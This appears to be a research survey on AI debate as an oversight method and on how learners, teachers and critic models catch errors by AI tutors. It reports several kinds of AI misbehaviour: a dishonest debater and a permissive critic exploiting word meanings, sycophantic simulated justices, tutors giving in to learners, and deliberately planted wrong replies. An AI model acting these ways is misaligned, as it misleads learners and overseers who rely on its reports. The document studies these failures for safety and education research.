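Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate a judge needs to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. Suppose Alice's computation consists of *s* simple logical operations. She writes down the result of each one, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the result of that operation and its two inputs, which takes at most

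log₂ *s* + 3

bits, rounding the logarithm up. For 100 operations that is 10 bits, and for a million it is 23. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Their formula is less generous for long computations, since a trillion operations would take 43, but that is still very few.

The calculation shows how little the judge would have to read if Bob could always find the error, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because a person may need a lot of context to understand even one disputed claim.

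### What a debate-based safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. A safety case sketched in 2025 for an AI system trained through debate requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments. The researchers believed that a forthcoming protocol would do this, provided the reasoning was not sensitive to small changes in probabilities. They also assumed that using human answers, or simulations of them, would reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions the debates raised.

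A developer using this safety case would have to show that the system's important claims have stable supporting arguments. Researchers disagree about how often such arguments are likely to exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify in a debate.

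Both views may be right, for different kinds of claims. Many studies can together support the claim that a drug works, even if a few of them are bad. The claim that a program has no security hole is harder to support this way, because a single hole makes it false. Overlapping tests may make the argument more stable, but someone has to show that they would catch a well-hidden flaw.

### Proofs and experiments

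The theorems describe ideal debaters who follow the protocol as well as their computing power allows. They can't show that training produces such debaters, that language models can give Bob's probabilities accurately, or that real arguments are stable. The evidence that obfuscated arguments occur in practice comes from a small group of human debaters, who were looking for ways to break the rules.

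Li and colleagues cite experiments with language models that used set-ups inspired by the theory, not these protocols. In two of them, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, debaters wrote ordinary speeches. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also argued freely, and were not allowed to concede under their instructions. None of these debaters had to assign probabilities to subclaims or show that an argument was too sensitive. The closest large-scale example Li and colleagues mention is the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

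Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as their theory predicts. A direct test of prover-estimator debate could start with long arguments that each contain one planted error, and sound arguments of the same length. Researchers could then measure whether the estimator's probabilities leave the prover with nothing to gain from the flawed arguments, and how many of the sound ones the protocol rejects.

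## Spotting unsupported explanations in AI tutoring

In the physics debates, at least one side usually knew the subject. A student alone with an AI tutor has no opponent to raise objections and often can't raise them without help, because checking an explanation requires the knowledge the student came to learn. Suppose a statistics student asks why a city's asthma admissions fell, and the tutor replies that a new bus lane cut traffic fumes. Someone who understands comparison groups would ask what happened in other cities. A beginner may take the reply as an example of how to reason about causes and make the same mistake with other data.

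### How many planted errors learners report

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, measured how often learners notice a chatbot's mistakes. They built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook and search the web as they worked. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

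Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. The study was quasi-experimental, so some of that gap may reflect other differences between the groups. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the low scores suggest many believed what the chatbot told them.

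Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works well for experts, but a beginner with no opinion will notice no conflict, and one with a false belief may notice a conflict only when the chatbot is right. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better. Those who trusted it less reported more of its errors, though this would show better judgment only if they did not also report more of its correct replies as errors.

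Even students looking for errors often miss them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power-engineering students analysed a ChatGPT o1 solution that contained three errors. Eleven found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. One student first solved the problem alone, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and did not know how to proceed. Solving a problem independently is usually a good check, but it fails when the student and the model make the same mistake.

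### When wrong feedback did not prevent learning

In a randomised experiment, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. One group received accurate feedback, one received feedback with errors half the time, one received feedback that always contained errors, and one received none. Learners improved significantly with accurate feedback and, more surprisingly, with feedback that always contained errors. Both groups gained more than the group without feedback.

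Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners who always received wrong feedback noticed the inaccuracies and thought harder about the problems. These learners did spend more time and report more confusion than those who received no feedback. Learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising inaccurate feedback.

The researchers do not report a significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. That group is probably closest to real use, since learners have less reason to check each reply from an AI tutor that makes occasional mistakes than from one that is always wrong. The experiment also used the same questions before and after the feedback, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with them.

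### Shorter replies and constant warnings

In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to a tutor's style. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving logical fallacies, but did not lead them to consult other sources more often. A gap in reasoning may be easier to see in a short reply, but a false fact can look just as plausible there as in a long one.

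The other chatbot always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every reply doesn't help learners decide which replies to check. It would be more useful if the tutor expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong, but that requires good calibration.

Learners who do notice a mistake may excuse it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students described five mistakes by human tutors and five by AI tutors, and usually explained away or downplayed them. One AI tutor agreed with a student that a program removed the non-string items from a list, when it actually removed the strings. The student realised this only after seeing model answers, and attributed the mistake to the AI's poor memory.

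### A strict critic and a permissive critic

A second system could check the tutor's reply before a learner relies on it. Sadhu and Dhor (2025), in *Hierarchical Pedagogical Oversight*, built one from several copies of a small language model, Llama-3-8B. It works in three phases:

1. Three agents summarise the conversation. One identifies the mathematical concept and the student's error, one describes the student's engagement and the tutor's tone, and one traces how the student's understanding has changed.
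2. A permissive critic and a strict critic argue over the quality of the tutor's reply. A devil's advocate challenges gaps in both arguments, and the critics revise them. If their defences are still unconvincing, the devil's advocate presses them again before they summarise.
3. A judge picks the winning argument, another agent looks for its remaining weakness, and a lead evaluator assigns the final labels.

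The labels record whether the tutor correctly identified the student's mistake and how useful its guidance was. Sadhu and Dhor tested the system on 1,214 conversations about middle-school mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over the two tasks.

| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One Llama-3-8B model | 0.695 |
| Three independent models | 0.768 |
| Agents that cooperate | 0.785 |
| Agents that argue without a moderator | 0.800 |
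| GPT-4o alone | 0.812 |
| Full system, without extra training | 0.825 |
| Full system, with extra training | 0.845 |

GPT-4o is an older model and received no training for this task. When the full system also went without extra training, it led GPT-4o by only 1.3 points, within the reported margin of error of 1.5. Removing the summaries lowered the system's score by 8.3 points, while removing the devil's advocate lowered it by 4.2, so the critics seem to need a good account of the conversation before their arguments can help.

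The main results give an accuracy of 91% for identifying mistakes and 89% for rating guidance. But the detailed breakdown of the guidance ratings implies an accuracy of only 84.5%:

| Correct label | Rated no guidance | Rated partial | Rated effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 382 | 41 | 8 |
| Partial guidance | 56 | 298 | 32 |
| Effective guidance | 12 | 39 | 346 |

In 41 cases, the system accepted an unhelpful reply as partial guidance. Typically, the tutor was polite but gave no useful information, and the permissive critic argued that encouragement counts as guidance. In one example, the tutor said "You're doing great! Keep trying." The strict critic objected that this had no mathematical content, but the judge sided with the permissive critic.

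The label is about guidance on the problem, though encouragement may well help a student too. The permissive critic won by stretching the word "guidance" to include encouragement, much as the dishonest debater in the iceberg example exploited two meanings of "displacement". Requiring the critic to quote the words that direct the student towards a solution might prevent this, but Sadhu and Dhor did not test such a rule.

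The strict critic caused errors too. The most common mistake (56 cases) was rating partial guidance as no guidance, often because the critic dismissed a subtle hint such as "Think about the denominator" as too vague. Overall, the system rated 107 replies too low and 81 too high.

The lowest label is also unclear. It is defined as giving the answer directly in the lead evaluator's instructions, but as "no guidance" in the error analysis. A tutor who gives the answer needs different advice from one who offers only encouragement. None of the guidance labels measures whether the tutor's explanation is correct, so a clear hint based on a false rule might still score well.

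The full process takes about 4.2 seconds per reply, compared with 0.4 seconds for one call to the small model. Sadhu and Dhor therefore recommend it for reviewing replies later rather than during a lesson.

### Right answers that hide flawed reasoning

AI tutors also judge students' explanations, and a correct final answer can mislead the tutor. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and making the result negative because the question has negative numbers. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3.

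The researchers used 20,964 responses from Eedi, a mathematics learning platform. Experts had identified 343 responses (about 1.6%) in which the student reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Two question types accounted for 245 (71%) of these, though this doesn't show which cases the models missed.

One of the two types was subtracting negative numbers. The other was finding *A* in *A*/10 = 9/15, which some students could answer correctly without understanding proportions. In both, a common faulty method happens to give the right answer for the numbers in the question. An equation such as 2*y* = 24 has no comparable shortcut and produced almost no such cases.

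Imran and Bulathwela then tested five models on 61 of the responses that had right answers but flawed reasoning. They used a separate sample to measure how often the models accepted sound reasoning.

| Model | Flawed reasoning detected | Sound reasoning accepted |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, trained for the task | 57% | 94.9% |
| BERT-base, trained for the task | Under 58% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 94.0% |
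| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.6% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6% | 55.3% |

The small trained models each detected at least 98% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers, but they apparently learned to treat a right answer as a sign of sound reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B detected as many flawed explanations as Gemini, but it also failed to accept nearly half of the sound ones. There were only 61 cases, so small differences in detection mean little, though Gemini's lead over T5 was statistically significant.

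The researchers' instructions explicitly warned the Gemini and Llama models about right answers with flawed reasoning. Detection was 84% with these instructions and 59% with instructions from earlier research. Giving Gemini more time to think slightly lowered its balanced accuracy, which weights each type of response equally.

Even Gemini would send teachers many false alarms, because flawed reasoning behind a right answer is rare. Imran and Bulathwela estimate about 4.3 false alarms for every genuine case, but they appear to apply the false-alarm rate for sound answers to all other responses, including wrong answers that do reveal misconceptions. About 600 of 1,000 typical responses would be right answers with sound explanations, and about 16 would be right answers with flawed ones. If a school screened only these right answers, Gemini would wrongly flag about 36 of the sound explanations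 and catch about 13 or 14 of the flawed ones, which is still roughly 2.6 false alarms for each genuine case.

Teachers can avoid some of the problem by checking whether common faulty methods give the right answer to a question and, if they do, changing the numbers. A follow-up question, such as (−5) − (−8), would also reveal the misconception, so a model would not have to infer it from one explanation.

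The same weakness appears in logic tutoring. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* tested seven AI feedback agents on propositional logic, the study of how statements combine with words such as "and" and "if". The agents almost always recognised the best possible steps, but they tended to reject valid but less efficient steps and approve incorrect ones. A student who reasons correctly in an unusual way could therefore receive worse feedback than one who makes a familiar-looking mistake.

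### Teachers who approve each message

A qualified teacher is a stronger judge than a learner. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in which teachers supervised an AI tutor for 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When students in the tutoring group answered a question wrongly, the platform randomly connected them to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a model trained for teaching. In LearnLM sessions, one of 17 expert tutors reviewed every message the model drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it.

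Tutors approved 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 74.4%. Counting edits of only one or two characters, which were usually changes to emojis, the approval rate was 76.4%. The main reasons for the 926 edits were:

- Pacing (44.3%), often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had found the answer.
- Factual or contextual clarity (33.6%).
- Tone or persona (19.5%).

A review after the trial found no harmful content. It found errors in five drafts, all of which the tutors had corrected. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another switched to a different language. The other three got details of the conversation wrong, for example saying the student had chosen "certain" when the student had chosen "impossible".

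The LearnLM Team and Eedi report this as an error rate of 0.1% across all 3,617 drafts. But the review they describe covered only the drafts that tutors had edited, so it would have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved. If 1% of the approved drafts contained errors, there would be about 27 more, and the reported rate would still be 0.1%.

A tutor's approval of a message doesn't show how carefully the tutor checked it. Many tutors were dividing their attention, and 82.4% named the ability to support several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. Edgell (2026) warns that AI feedback in language learning can fail in ways that even teachers struggle to detect. To measure how well tutors check, researchers could plant errors in some drafts and count how many of those drafts the tutors approve, blocking them before they reach students.

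The trial's conditions also made errors less likely. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, so it did not have to diagnose the mistake itself. It was instructed to ask short questions and not give the answer, which left less room for false statements than a long explanation would. The researchers caution that the results offer limited evidence about subjects such as history, where students have to interpret sources and argue for a view.

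Students did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with human tutors. After a LearnLM session, they had a 66.2% chance of correctly answering the first question on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The plausible range for this 5.5-point difference is from -1.4 to 12.4 points. A teacher had reviewed LearnLM's messages, so these results don't show how students would have done without that supervision.

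### Teaching people to question an argument

Learners could practise finding weak arguments themselves instead of relying on someone else to check the tutor. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, a system developed for this purpose. LFTutor discusses a fallacious statement with someone who believes the statement is sound.

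LFTutor uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into a claim, grounds (the evidence) and a warrant (the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim). In the bus-lane argument, the claim is that the lane reduced asthma admissions, the grounds are the 12% fall, and the warrant is that the fall would not have happened without the lane.

At each turn, LFTutor goes through four steps:

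1. It checks whether the learner has raised a new point of disagreement or repeated an old one. If the learner has only repeated an earlier point, LFTutor asks for new support and skips the next two steps.
2. It works out whether the learner wants an explanation, has given no evidence, has left out the connecting assumption, or has made a complete but flawed argument.
3. It chooses one matching strategy, which is to explain, ask for evidence, challenge an assumption or refute the argument.
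4. It writes a reply, and another model checks that the reply follows the strategy.

Suppose a learner defends the bus lane by repeating that admissions fell 12%. LFTutor should ask why the fall shows the lane worked. The learner then has to find the missing comparison, instead of just being told the argument is a fallacy.

Ordinary language models often gave in too easily. Shi and colleagues simulated tutoring conversations, and GPT-4o with basic instructions kept to its position in only 8.7% of them. Warning it about common tutoring problems raised this to 48.1%, and LFTutor reached 87.9%. Removing LFTutor's final check on replies cut the share of conversations in which it adequately asked for evidence from about 96% to 55%.

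Twenty people also debated with LFTutor and with the basic tutor, using statements from US presidential debates that participants had considered logically valid. On average, they rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the basic tutor 3.35. These ratings don't show whether people became better at spotting fallacies in new arguments. Testing that would require learners to judge unfamiliar arguments, including some sound ones, before and after the lessons.

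Keeping to a position is also useful only when the position is right. LFTutor assumes from the start that the statement is flawed, so it may challenge a learner who defends the statement well as persistently as one who defends it badly.

Students could also practice finding planted errors. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system in which children configure their own chatbots. If a child's instructions are unclear or too general, the system secretly rewrites the chatbot's replies to make them fluent but wrong, and it stops once the instructions improve. However, this may teach children that clear instructions guarantee a true answer.

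### Simulated justices who rarely object

Lawyers preparing for the US Supreme Court practise answering questions the justices may ask. In *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues tested AI systems that play individual justices in these rehearsals. Each system receives the facts of a case, the legal question and the argument so far, and produces the justice's next remark. Most of the models detected over 80% of logical fallacies in seven of the ten categories tested.

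The simulated justices did much worse when a lawyer's behaviour called for an objection. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tested this with statements written by GPT-4o, 50 for each of three kinds of behaviour: breaking courtroom decorum, provoking the justice politically, and conceding much of the lawyer's own case to the other side. Another model judged whether the simulated justice had called out the behaviour. Even the best systems objected to breaches of decorum less than 40% of the time, and to political provocations and concessions less than 10% of the time.

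Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy. The results are consistent with that, but the models may instead have failed to notice that the lawyer had changed sides. Detecting the switch requires remembering what the lawyer argued earlier, whereas a fallacy can be visible in a single statement. Asking each model in a new conversation whether the lawyer had contradicted themselves would help distinguish the two explanations.

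The tests also assume that a real justice would object. That is reasonable when a lawyer abandons the case without explanation, but a justice might welcome a concession and move on to the next question. Comparing the simulations with real hearings in which lawyers made large concessions would give a fairer standard.

Evaluators, including law students, found the simulated questions very realistic and often rated them as highly as the real justices' remarks. Yet even the best system covered at most 41% of the detailed legal issues the justices raised. A lawyer who practised only with a simulator could find its questions convincing and still be unprepared for the objection that decides the case.
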